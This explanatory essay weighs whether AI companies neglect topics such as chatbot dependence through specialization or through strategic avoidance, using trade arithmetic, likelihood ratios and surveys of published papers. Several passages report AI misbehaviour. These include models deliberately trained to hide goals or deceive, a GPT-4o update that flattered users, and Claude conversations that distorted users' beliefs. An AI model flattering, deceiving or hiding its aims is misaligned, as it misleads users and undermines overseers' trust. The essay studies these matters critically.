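# How to tell research specialization from strategic avoidance at AI companies

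## What do specialization and strategic avoidance mean, and what does each predict?

Companies that build AI systems publish a large part of the research on how those systems go wrong. They write a great deal about some risks but very little about others, such as emotional attachment to chatbots. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) ran keyword searches over papers that five leading companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published between January 2020 and March 2025. The searches found about six papers on how AI systems influence people's behavior, and none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. By then, Character.ai, which offers chatbots that play characters, was facing lawsuits alleging that its bots encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them.

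Specialization means that companies leave a subject to people who are better placed to study it. Psychologists know more about dependence than machine-learning engineers do, and no research staff can cover everything. Strategic avoidance means that the companies would rather not know what the research would find, or would rather the public did not. The two explanations call for different remedies. If outsiders can do this work at a lower cost, governments and foundations should pay them to do it. If the companies are avoiding bad news, grants will achieve little without access to the companies' data, and regulators have a reason to demand disclosure.

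*Specialization* means that a company leaves a topic to others because they would give up less other work to study it. *Strategic avoidance* means that a company leaves a topic alone, or leaves its results unpublished, because the findings could lead to lost sales, lawsuits or regulation. It doesn't include hiding a useful training method from rivals, which is guarding a trade secret. A third explanation is *drift*, in which the company's incentives shape what its researchers work on without anyone deciding to avoid a topic.

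One company can show all three. It might leave mathematical theory to universities for good reasons, withhold an awkward study of job losses, and never consider chatbot companionship. So it makes sense to ask whether a company is specializing or avoiding only about a particular topic, not about the company as a whole.

### Comparative advantage

Specialization rests on an idea from the economics of trade. The party with the *comparative advantage* in a task is the one that gives up least other work by taking it on, even if another party is faster at it. Take two kinds of research: model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do, and bias audits, which check whether its outputs treat groups of people differently without justification. Suppose, with invented figures, that the work takes this long:

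| | One model evaluation | One bias audit | What an audit costs in evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 2 researcher-months | 4 researcher-months | 2 |
| University | 10 researcher-months | 5 researcher-months | ½ |

The company is faster at both audits and evaluations. But its staff could finish two evaluations in the four months they spend on an audit, while the university gives up only half an evaluation for each audit. The university should therefore do the audits.

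With 20 researcher-months each, the company and the university can produce more by specializing. If the company spends 12 researcher-months on evaluations and 8 on audits, and the university splits its time evenly, they produce seven evaluations and four audits in total. If the company does only evaluations and the university does only audits, they produce ten evaluations and four audits in the same total researcher time.

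This division of labor works only if the university has the data an audit requires and somebody pays its researchers, and the company has some control over both. The five-month figure for a university audit assumes that the university has the data. If the company withholds its usage records and the university must gather its own, an audit might take 25 months. Each audit would then take the university as long as two and a half evaluations, compared with two for the company, so the company would have the comparative advantage in auditing. A company that cites specialization while withholding the data may therefore have eliminated the university's advantage itself. If nobody pays the university's researchers, the company's withdrawal from auditing leads to more evaluations but no audits.

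### The case for specialization

OpenAI has made nearly this same argument. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for independent work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Business Today (2026) put the fund's total, including OpenAI's contribution, at more than £27 million. In its announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said that labs like itself have an advantage in research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing power, but that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage." It wanted outsiders to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that might not fit any one organization's plans.

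The fund is substantial, but its subjects include complexity theory, game theory and cryptography, where a disappointing result would be unlikely to embarrass OpenAI. And if labs should do the work that requires privileged access, as the company argues, then OpenAI should probably study chatbot dependence itself, including how people become attached to its chatbot, ChatGPT, because it holds the conversation records.

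The simplest reason to leave work to others is limited staff. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, which explains how the company's economists choose topics, describes them as "a small team within an AI lab" that cannot produce every answer and looks to universities, governments and bodies such as the World Bank for the rest. This is believable, since every research group has to choose. But the same reason would fit any omission equally well, so it cannot explain why a company leaves out one subject and keeps another.

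Credibility is a stronger reason, because a company cannot fix a lack of it by hiring more people. *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, from October 2024, explains why Miles Brundage gave up a senior post at OpenAI after leading its policy research. He thought that "some kinds of policy research are better done externally", and that this is true more often of policy research than of safety and security work. He wrote that people are right to question policy ideas from an industry with a financial stake in them, and that working at OpenAI affected how others heard him, however impartial he tried to be.

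Two years later, New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026) summarized the interviews in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员,开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司?* ("Why are top AI researchers starting to defect from their own companies?"). One person had left because they believed research on unemployment and social transition would go better outside the companies. Brundage, who has since founded AVERI, an independent auditing organization, said that you do not want companies grading their own homework.

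Expertise can also explain a division of labor. After OpenAI fired them in the autumn of 2026, safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that safety staff see risks first but rely on outside experts to work out what to do about them. They added that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to work this way. OpenAI says the three violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, while they maintain that they followed the norms of the time. Whoever is right about the firings, the letter is good evidence that some people inside the company saw dividing the work with outsiders as part of their job.

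The companies do not appear to follow comparative advantage very closely. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They suggest that universities might be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a model's internal workings into concepts people can understand, because it does not require the largest models and lends itself to publishable papers. Yet 24% of the companies' papers were on that subject, the second-largest share of any topic. This does not prove that the companies are ignoring comparative advantage, since universities could be well suited to the work without having the comparative advantage in it. But it is hard to see the companies' research agenda as a list of things only they can do.

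Even the companies' widely accepted advantage in access to models is uneven. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who feel they must join a company to work on the best systems, and company employees who say they have little more access than academics.

### The case for avoidance, and for drift

Strauss and colleagues argue that avoidance makes economic sense. A company profits from its product, so it has reason not to research thoroughly, or not to publicize, anything that could slow the product's adoption or lead to regulation. Detailed records of how people use an AI system can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and Strauss and colleagues call keeping those records private "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure." Their argument establishes a motive but doesn't show that any company acted on it, and nearly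 every company that sells a product has the same motive.

Former employees have described what strategic avoidance would look like. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a chilling effect on publishing research about risks and of the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff. In December 2025, WIRED cited four people who said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy (excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). OpenAI said that it had only expanded the team's scope. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes an internal message from the same report that defends the company as "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world",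 which people expect to build solutions. This defense does not appeal to specialization, since it does not name anyone better placed to study the harm. A reader could take it as a principled view of what a company owes the public or as a polite reason for publishing less bad news.

Brundage's farewell essay also supports the strategic avoidance explanation. Besides the credibility of outsiders, he cited the difficulty of publishing on all the topics he cared about from inside a company whose output so many people scrutinized. He considered some constraints on publishing reasonable, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but they had become too much for him. Since a single essay by a well-informed insider supports both explanations, an outsider should not expect to tell them apart by reading statements of motive alone.

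Drift would leave the same gaps even if nobody held a manuscript back. For example, a manager might approve projects that are likely to improve the next model. Researchers would notice which proposals get staff and which papers lead to promotion. After a few years, they might no longer propose studies of chatbot dependence, even though no manager had ever rejected one. Varma (2026), in *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research*, describes a field in which "science is guided by incentives rather than decrees." In this account, researchers gain salaries, careers and prestige by doing work that suits the companies, so nobody needs to punish other work.

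Besides money, Strauss and colleagues point to a belief common among the founders of alignment research, that the gravest danger lies in the AI model itself and its potential to act autonomously. Someone who sincerely holds that view will study models in the laboratory and neglect *deployment-stage research*, the study of what happens once people and businesses use a system. Pamela Mishkin, who used to lead economic research at OpenAI, gave a related account in the New York Magazine interviews, according to 不懂经. She said that debate about AI safety had long been split between present harms such as discrimination and the distant prospect of human extinction, and that the economic shocks in between were easy to overlook.

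Hiring can also change who is able to do the research. Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May, all of whom study AI's effect on jobs. Some observers worried that corporate backing could distort how such people approach their work. Hiring also matters for the specialization argument because comparative advantage depends on who employs the experts. A company that recruits them from universities reduces the universities' ability to do the research it leaves undone.

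### How much a piece of evidence can show

All three explanations predict missing papers, so counting them cannot distinguish between the explanations. Evidence is useful when it is much more probable under one explanation than under another. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other.

Suppose a company refuses to share its chat logs with outside researchers, and that companies practicing avoidance would refuse nine times in ten. Suppose companies practicing specialization would refuse six times in ten, since sharing logs is expensive and raises privacy problems. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely, and had ruled out others, should now put the probability of avoidance at 60%. If specializing companies would refuse only one time in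 ten, the ratio would be 9 and the probability of avoidance 90%. Nobody has measured these frequencies for AI companies, so the numbers are judgments, but writing them down at least lets two people see where they disagree.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios from different pieces of evidence is valid only if the pieces are independent under each explanation. For example, a cautious legal department might block both data sharing and outside grants, so treating those as two separate signs of avoidance would count the same cause twice.

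The gap in research on chatbot addiction shows how hard it can be to tell specialization from avoidance. Strauss and colleagues also searched the papers of six American universities and found about 16 on behavioral topics, none of which covered addiction or relationships either. If the companies had left the subject to outsiders with a comparative advantage, we would expect those outsiders to have studied it. They may have lacked the data, which would count against the companies. But the subject may also have been too new for anyone to have published much, or the papers may have used words that the search did not include. In either of those cases, the gap would be weak evidence of anyone's motives.

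### Five tests

Critics of the companies have proposed or implied five ways to get better evidence. Each starts from a *neglected topic*, meaning one on which a company publishes less than expected from a stated *baseline*, such as the topic's share of university papers. In the table, "damaging" describes findings that could reduce the company's sales or lead to lawsuits or regulation.

| Test | Specialization predicts | Strategic avoidance predicts | Drift predicts |
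|---|---|---|---|
| **Interest test:** are the neglected topics those whose findings could harm the company? | No special link to damaging findings; outsiders have the right skills or methods for the neglected topics | Topics with potentially damaging findings predominate | The company neglects damaging topics, and also harmless ones that do nothing for its products |
| **Data test:** does the company give outsiders the data they need to study what it leaves to them? | Yes, since outsiders cannot do their share without it | No, or only for topics unlikely to produce damaging findings | Seldom, because no team has a reason to arrange access |
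| **Funding test:** does the company pay for outside work on the topic or hinder it? | It pays, or at least stays out of the way | It pays for safer topics and obstructs work on this one | Its money follows its own agenda, without hostility to other work |
| **Timing test:** do the gaps change when commercial or legal pressure changes? | No; they change when outsiders gain or lose skills, staff or access | They widen soon after something raises the price of bad findings | They widen slowly as the company becomes more commercial |
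| **Private-research test:** did the company study the topic internally and then stop the work or withhold the results? | No, or it passed on what it had | Yes, and it holds back bad results more often than good ones | It did little work on the topic, and left good and bad results unpublished alike |

The interest test and the data test come from Strauss and colleagues, who present them as arguments about incentives and access without using those names. Delaney and colleagues had already tried an early form of the interest test. They compared what the three companies published on each kind of safety research with what the companies stood to gain from it in reputation, regulatory compliance and more useful products. They wanted to help funders predict which gaps would persist, and did not accuse anyone of hiding anything.

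Critics only imply the other three tests. Strauss and colleagues imply the timing test when they observe that corporate attention to bias has waned as the race to sell AI products has intensified, as do WIRED's sources when they claim that OpenAI became more guarded. Strauss and colleagues also call for safe harbors, which would protect companies from legal liability for sharing data and researchers from liability for studying it. That proposal makes sense only if legal risk currently holds such work back, which is half of the funding test. The other half, whether the company pays, follows from the specialization argument. The private-research test follows from complaints like Kokotajlo's about what a company allows its researchers to publish.

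A company can pass one of these tests on one subject and fail it on another. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The data test now counts in OpenAI's favor on those subjects. But we can infer very little from the arrangement about whether a psychologist could get the records needed to study emotional dependence.

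Of the five tests, the private-research test should separate specialization from avoidance most sharply. Comparative advantage concerns the cost of doing research, and a company that has finished a study has already spent most of that money. Even if others could have done the study more cheaply, that is no reason to keep the results private. Delaney and colleagues point out other possible reasons: the results might help competitors or hostile governments, or show attackers how to get around a safeguard. Sometimes nobody at the company wants to take the trouble to write a paper.

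## Are the neglected topics the ones that could hurt the company?

The interest test measures how much the topics a company neglects overlap with the topics whose findings could cost it money. Strauss and colleagues have made the largest count of this kind, but their detailed figures support the avoidance explanation less than their headline figure does.

Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from the five companies and from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. To find the safety research, they first kept papers whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "safety", "bias" or "oversight", which removed about half. They then used an OpenAI language model to check the rest, which removed roughly two-thirds of those. The model sorted the remaining 1,178 papers on safety and reliability into eight categories,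 including alignment, privacy, and ethics and bias. They divided credit for papers with authors from several institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

The headline figure comes from a separate search of the titles and abstracts of all the papers on generative AI, whether or not they concerned safety, for words linked to eight high-risk subjects. Only 4% of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'. The 4% is a share of everything the companies published on generative AI, and only about 16% of that was safety research. Even the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by Strauss's own organization, misreports it as showing that 96% of the companies' safety output stops short of deployment.

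The difference between companies and universities is also small in absolute terms. The five companies published 67 papers on these subjects in more than five years. If they had covered the subjects at the universities' rate, they would have published about 93, or 26 more.

### Which risks do the companies leave out?

The eight subjects look very different when compared separately. Overall, the universities published 2.3 papers on generative AI for every one from the companies, so a ratio well above 2.3 means the companies neglect the subject relative to the universities. The last column shows how many papers the companies would have published on each subject if they had devoted the same share of their output to it as the universities did.

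| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper | Company papers expected at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 | 23 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 | 15 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 | 7 |
| Influence on behavior | 16 | 6 | 2.7 | 7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 | 6 |
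| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 1.2 | 12 |
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 | |

The rows add up to slightly more than the totals of 67 and 217 that Strauss and colleagues report, probably because of rounding or because a few papers matched two searches.

The companies' publication record doesn't fit a simple reading of the interest test, which predicts that they would publish least where they face the most legal danger. Nearly 30 copyright lawsuits were under way against AI developers when Strauss and colleagues wrote, yet the companies' output on copyright was at least in line with the universities' rate. Invented facts in legal documents had also become a liability risk, and the companies published twice as many papers on accuracy as that rate would predict. On influence over people's behavior, where critics are most suspicious, the companies fell only about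 one paper short of the universities' rate.

Misinformation and medicine have the widest gaps. The gap in medicine has an obvious innocent explanation, since Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington run hospitals and AI companies don't. The misinformation gap looks worse for the companies, but it depends on treating misinformation and accuracy as separate subjects. If they are combined, the universities published 81 papers on false statements and the companies 32, a ratio of 2.5, which is almost the same as the ratio for generative AI as a whole. There is a case for keeping them separate, because the accuracy search looked for errors that a model makes by itself, while the misinformation search also looked for spam and phishing, which people commit. Still, a gap that depends on how the subjects are divided is weak evidence that the companies are avoiding one of them.

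Most of the counts are also too small to support firm conclusions. One more company paper on copyright would make the ratio 1 to 1, and one fewer would make it 3 to 1. The companies wrote 30% of all the papers in the two groups. For misinformation, medicine and accuracy, a rough calculation gives less than a one in a hundred chance that their share would differ this much from 30% by luck. The differences for the other five subjects could easily be due to chance.

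The keywords are another problem. The search for behavioral papers used words such as "sycophancy", "persuasion" and "addictive", but also "reward-hacking", which means that a model scores well in training without doing the task it is supposed to learn. A laboratory study of reward hacking would count as research on behavioral risk, while a study of lonely users might not. In medicine, Strauss and colleagues classed only 26% of the matching papers as safety research. The rest presumably include many papers on what AI can do for doctors, and a shortage of those is weak evidence that a company fears bad news.

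Counting citations instead of papers changes the ranking again. The companies' nine medical papers drew 1,239 citations and the universities' 53 drew 880, which is close to the companies' usual lead. By this measure the companies do worst on advertising and hiring, with 39 citations to the universities' 279. Paper counts are probably the better guide to avoidance, because they reflect what a company chose to work on, while citations reflect what other people found useful. But it might be reasonable to use citations to measure how much the public has learned from the companies about a risk.

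The most serious weakness is that the table includes no harmless subjects for comparison. Strauss and colleagues chose all eight subjects because they are risky, so the table cannot show whether companies neglect risky subjects more than safe ones that contribute just as little to building a better model. Two of their other observations suggest that companies neglect both. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, the systems that screen what users type and what a model produces. A company might want to show off good systems, though it might also worry about helping people get around them. The companies had also published almost nothing on the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, even though they were about to sell them. Gaps like these fit drift or slowness better than avoidance.

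### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline can determine the result of the interest test. Strauss and colleagues chose universities, which is sensible if universities study what needs studying, but university research may itself follow industry. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that one in three peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots, involves a conflict of interest with industry. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers with authors from both their companies and their universities, but they note that academics constantly move between universities and company laboratories. A professor who hopes for a company job or grant may avoid the same subjects as the company. If so, the universities' rate is too low, and the comparison makes the companies look better than they should.

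Comparing the companies with the whole field of AI safety makes them look even more ordinary. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. More than a third are about interpretability, while about 1% study people and 0.8% draw on systems in use, so a company that published nothing on deployed systems would hardly stand out. However, the field includes the companies' own papers, which other researchers cite heavily, so this comparison partly measures the companies against themselves.

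In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences for work on chatbot addiction and on deskilling, the gradual loss of abilities that people hand over to AI. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. Of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, only ten touched on cognitive or mental health. Yet medical researchers had already published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that found doctors became worse at colonoscopies after getting used to AI assistance. The companies are therefore no more neglectful than computer scientists, but they are far behind medical researchers. Specialization would also predict that gap, since medical researchers are the right people to study how AI affects doctors.

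A critic who thinks research should follow use could compare a company's papers with what people do with chatbots, rather than with other people's papers, but the result would depend on the choice of usage data. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a survey of Reddit posts in which therapy and companionship were the top uses in 2025. They also cite a report on ChatGPT, on which OpenAI collaborated, in which practical guidance, writing and looking things up account for nearly 78% of use. The shortage of research on companionship looks much more serious judged by the Reddit survey than by the ChatGPT report.

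Researchers have to choose the baseline before they count, because choosing it afterwards lets them make almost any company look negligent or blameless. It also helps to check whether the gap remains with a second baseline. The gap on deskilling is reasonably well supported, because companies say little about it while doctors, psychologists and educators have studied it enough to show that it deserves attention.

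### Forecasting gaps from incentives

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues started from the companies' incentives and forecast which gaps would last. Forecasting is a fairer way to check the interest test, because nobody can adjust a forecast after seeing the result.

The 80 papers they sorted came from three of the same companies and appeared between January 2022 and July 2024. They weighed three incentives. Reputation is whether the work would attract customers and talented staff or prevent an embarrassing incident, regulation is whether it would help the company comply with present or likely rules, and usefulness is whether it would also improve the product. The largest area, with 39% of the papers, was improving human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. It does well on all three incentives because such training makes a chatbot less offensive, less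 likely to produce something illegal and much more helpful.

Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to stay neglected:

- *Model organisms of misalignment* are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave, in order to study the problem on a small scale, as biologists study mice. The companies had published one paper.
- *Multi-agent safety* concerns the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, such as collusion. The companies had published nothing that met the criteria.
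- *Safety by design* means building AI by new methods that give strong theoretical grounds, ideally a mathematical proof, for believing that it is safe. The companies had published two papers.

Only the forecast for model organisms rests on avoidance. Delaney and colleagues thought that such research might alarm the public, encourage regulation and create legal trouble, since a court is more likely to find a company negligent if it could be shown to have known how its product could go wrong. They expected companies to neglect multi-agent safety because it is hard to say who is to blame when several companies' systems cause an accident together, so no company has much reason to prevent one. They expected the same for safety by design because it is a long way from any product.

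The forecast for model organisms was wrong. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, from March 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged teams of colleagues to discover it. Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic might continue this work because its researchers had pioneered it, but OpenAI took it up too. Its *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, from June 2025, examined why models that had learned to give bad answers in one narrow field also misbehaved in others.

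The forecast about multi-agent safety was right for a while. Strauss and colleagues still found hardly any company research on agents' safety up to March 2025. In December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published *Distributional AGI Safety*, which deals with the risks of large networks of cooperating agents. The forecast was at most half wrong, though, because Delaney and colleagues had noticed that DeepMind already had a team working on games and multi-agent systems, and they expected the topic to matter more as companies began to sell agents.

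Safety by design appears to be the best remaining example of a neglected topic. The British government, not a company, made the £59 million investment in the Safeguarded AI program that Delaney and colleagues mention. Google DeepMind contributed to the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which describes a way to protect a model against malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. But the method builds a secure system around an ordinary model rather than replacing the way companies make models.

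Three forecasts are too few to prove much, but they fit drift better than strategic avoidance. Companies became most active in the area they supposedly had legal reasons to avoid, and the area that stayed neglected was merely unprofitable. A defender of strategic avoidance might answer that model organisms are artificial, so publishing on them doesn't show that any product is dangerous, and that the work improves a company's reputation among safety researchers. This is plausible, but Delaney and colleagues weighed the same considerations beforehand and concluded the opposite, which shows how hard it is to tell what is in a company's interest.

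The question is hard partly because legal danger can encourage research as well as discourage it. Chalkidis and Søgaard list regulatory compliance as one reason companies work so much on hate speech and discrimination. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) offer a way to tell which effect will be stronger. Companies often disclose problems they can afford to fix. But in the asbestos industry and at Exxon, researchers discovered harms that the companies could not remove without giving up their profits, and the companies kept quiet.

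If this is right, the interest test should include how much fixing the problem would cost the company, as well as how bad the finding would look. A chatbot that invents fewer facts is easier to sell, so companies have good reason to publish on accuracy even while people sue over it. A chatbot that encourages people to log off is harder to sell, and although Chalkidis and Søgaard recommend building one, they see no economic reason for a company to do it. Under the revised test, we would therefore expect companies to be silent on dependence and deskilling but not on accuracy, which matches the evidence better than a simple count of lawsuits. Because the revision was made after seeing the data, it still needs testing on subjects that nobody has counted yet.

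Companies can also misjudge their own interest. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively. The AI Disclosures Project quotes the company's admission that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy" and blames competitive pressure for the failure. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert considered it an honest technical mistake. Either way, the lack of an evaluation embarrassed OpenAI, and a company acting purely in its own interest would have run one, at least in private.

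### Do all the companies leave the same topics?

Comparing companies can avoid some of these problems. Companies that specialize should neglect different topics, because their staff, products and histories differ, while companies that all fear the same lawsuits should neglect the same topics.

The Georgetown research center CSET compared a decade of papers from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found that the companies concentrated on quite different parts of AI, but none appeared to prioritize interpretability or fairness. Delaney and colleagues later found similar differences in emphasis. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, while DeepMind was the company with a record on multi-agent systems.

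The six companies neglected few-shot learning, which is learning from a handful of examples, and federated learning, which trains a model on many devices without collecting their data in one place. Neither topic could embarrass a company, so companies evidently leave the same gaps for reasons that have nothing to do with liability. Their neglect of fairness, taken alone, would seem to support shared liability as an explanation, since a study of fairness can reveal that a product discriminates.

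Chalkidis and Søgaard provide a more recent and wider comparison. They searched the technical reports and safety documents that seven developers issued with their models between 2022 and 2025. The developers were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI from the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek from China. The documents regularly covered discrimination, harmful content, malicious use and factual errors, but all seven developers gave far less attention to deskilling, addiction and other effects on the mind.

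American and Chinese companies face different laws and courts, so fear of the same lawsuits cannot easily explain a gap they share. A shared commercial interest could explain it, because all seven companies want people to use their assistants. Chalkidis and Søgaard also suggest an innocent explanation, that researchers prefer problems that are easy to identify and measure. A violent image is visible immediately, but the loss of a skill may take months to appear and doesn't show up in any single conversation. Chalkidis and Søgaard say their list of causes is based heavily on their own perception.

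The comparison is also flawed, because specialization predicts different gaps only if the companies divide the work among themselves. If they all leave a topic to hospitals and psychology departments, they will all have the same gap. The comparison is most informative for topics that outsiders cannot take over, because specialization would not explain why all the companies neglect them.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) identifies several such topics by comparing 186 developer reports, published when models were released, with 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. The paper describes a "stark division of labor", which partly fits specialization, because outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously than developers did. But developers seldom reported on where their training data came from,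 what their computing infrastructure consists of, or how they treat the workers who label data and screen disturbing material. Only a developer can give an authoritative account of these things, so a comparative advantage held by universities can't explain the gap.

That rules out specialization for those topics, but it doesn't establish avoidance. In interviews, developers told Reuel and colleagues that they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped with product adoption or legal compliance. This closely matches drift. Some developers may have given this explanation to cover for avoidance, since disclosing poor pay for data workers would be bad publicity.

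The cross-company test would be sharper if it used the differences between companies' businesses. A company that earns its money from advertising has more to lose from research on manipulation than one that sells subscriptions, and a company that owns many data centers has more to lose from research on energy use. If companies are avoiding harmful topics, the company with the most to lose from a topic should publish the least on it, even compared with rivals that have similar staff. None of these surveys matches topics to companies in this way. The comparison would be worth making because shared research fashions or the difficulty of a subject could not explain that pattern as easily. It would have to allow for expertise, however, since the advertising company may also employ the people who know most about persuasion.

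### Findings that companies published against their own interest

The strongest evidence against a general policy of avoidance is that companies sometimes publish research that such a policy would lead them to suppress. Anthropic published two examples in early 2026, on subjects on which the surveys had found almost no research.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software that protects users' privacy to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The study looked for conversations that might distort people's beliefs, or in which people left moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but with so many users that is still a lot of people. Some users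 sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Other results were more awkward for the company. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues say the rise coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but warn that the cause is uncertain and that the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed. Users also gave the risky conversations more approval than average. Since companies use people's approval to train chatbots, this suggests that a standard way to improve the product may make the problem worse.

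The other Anthropic study was about deskilling. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 software developers a learning task and let a randomly chosen group use AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which relies on the experiment for its own argument, those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it, and they did not finish the task significantly faster. Participants who delegated the work to the AI did worst. The sample is small, but the result is unwelcome for a company that sells AI to programmers, because it casts doubt on whether AI speeds up their work and whether using it is good for them.

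These studies appeared after the period that Strauss and colleagues covered. They weaken the idea that liability keeps all companies equally silent, because Anthropic faces the same American courts as OpenAI. Saunders's spring 2026 commentary, *AI Politics 13*, contrasts Anthropic's behavior with press reports that OpenAI had shelved several studies on politically sensitive subjects. If both accounts are accurate, the difference comes from how the companies are run or how they want to appear.

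The study of Claude conversations also fits the specialization argument unusually well. Only Anthropic could do this part of the work, because no outsider had access to the 1.5 million private chats.

### Can silence and candor both be strategic?

Saunders credits Anthropic for publishing uncomfortable findings, but adds that its brand depends partly on doing so, "which is itself a strategic posture." He may well be right, since a company that wants a reputation for honesty has to admit something now and then. But if critics treat silence about a risk as hiding the truth and a damaging study as image-polishing, nothing the company publishes or withholds can count as evidence against them.

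Anyone who counts silence on a damaging subject as evidence for avoidance has to count publication as evidence against it, whatever the exact probabilities. Suppose that silence is as likely as the refusal to share chat logs was in the earlier example, nine times in ten under avoidance and six in ten under specialization. Silence then raises the probability of avoidance only from 50% to 60%. On the same assumptions, an avoiding company would publish one time in ten and a specializing company four times in ten. Publication therefore has a likelihood ratio of one to four and lowers the probability of avoidance from 50% to 20%. With these figures, publication is stronger evidence than silence because silence is common under both explanations.

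A critic can still defend a theory of strategic candor if they predict in advance which bad news a calculating company would release. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who write mainly about social media, describe several habits that could serve as predictions. Companies promote research that is true but puts the blame on users. Facebook, for instance, argued in one study that users' choices did more than its algorithm to cause polarization. Companies also like to report on remedies that worked. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on a failed attempt to reduce hate speech, although the company must have had some failures.

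A company acting strategically might also require weaker evidence for favorable findings than for unfavorable ones. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta used a lenient standard of statistical significance in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. Research with Meta on the 2020 American election used a stricter standard, under which a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform was inconclusive. Stricter standards are often good practice when a study tests many outcomes at once, so it is the difference between the studies that is suspicious.

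The experiment on programmers is moderately consistent with strategic candor. Its findings apply to AI assistance in general, so they hurt Anthropic's rivals about as much as Anthropic. Because the programmers who delegated the most to AI learned the least, a reader could also conclude that programmers just need to use the tools more wisely.

The study of Claude conversations is harder to explain away as image-building. It concerns Anthropic's own product, reports a problem that seems to be growing, and casts doubt on a training method without offering a proven replacement. It does put some of the responsibility on users by mentioning that people may have a deep-seated wish to defer to others, and its worst cases are also its rarest, which allows a reassuring headline. But a lawyer suing the company could still make good use of it.

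Even so, a few candid papers don't show that a company is open about every subject. Saunders notes that an internal survey of Anthropic's employees became public only through a leak. Delaney and colleagues worry that companies may design safety evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Someone counting papers would take those evaluations as a sign of openness. The interest test can identify subjects on which a company's silence deserves a closer look, but it doesn't measure how hard the company tried to find bad news on the subjects it does publish about.

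## Does the company give outsiders the data they would need?

A company that leaves a subject to universities because they can study it more cheaply has good reason to help them study it. The data test is to check whether it does. This tests the specialization argument more directly than counting papers, because dividing the work requires someone else who can do it, and on some subjects the company decides whether anyone else can by sharing or withholding data.

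In the example of evaluations and bias audits, the university had the comparative advantage in auditing until the company withheld its usage logs. The advantage shifts to the company once an audit takes the university more than 20 researcher-months, because the university then gives up more than two evaluations per audit, while the company gives up only two.

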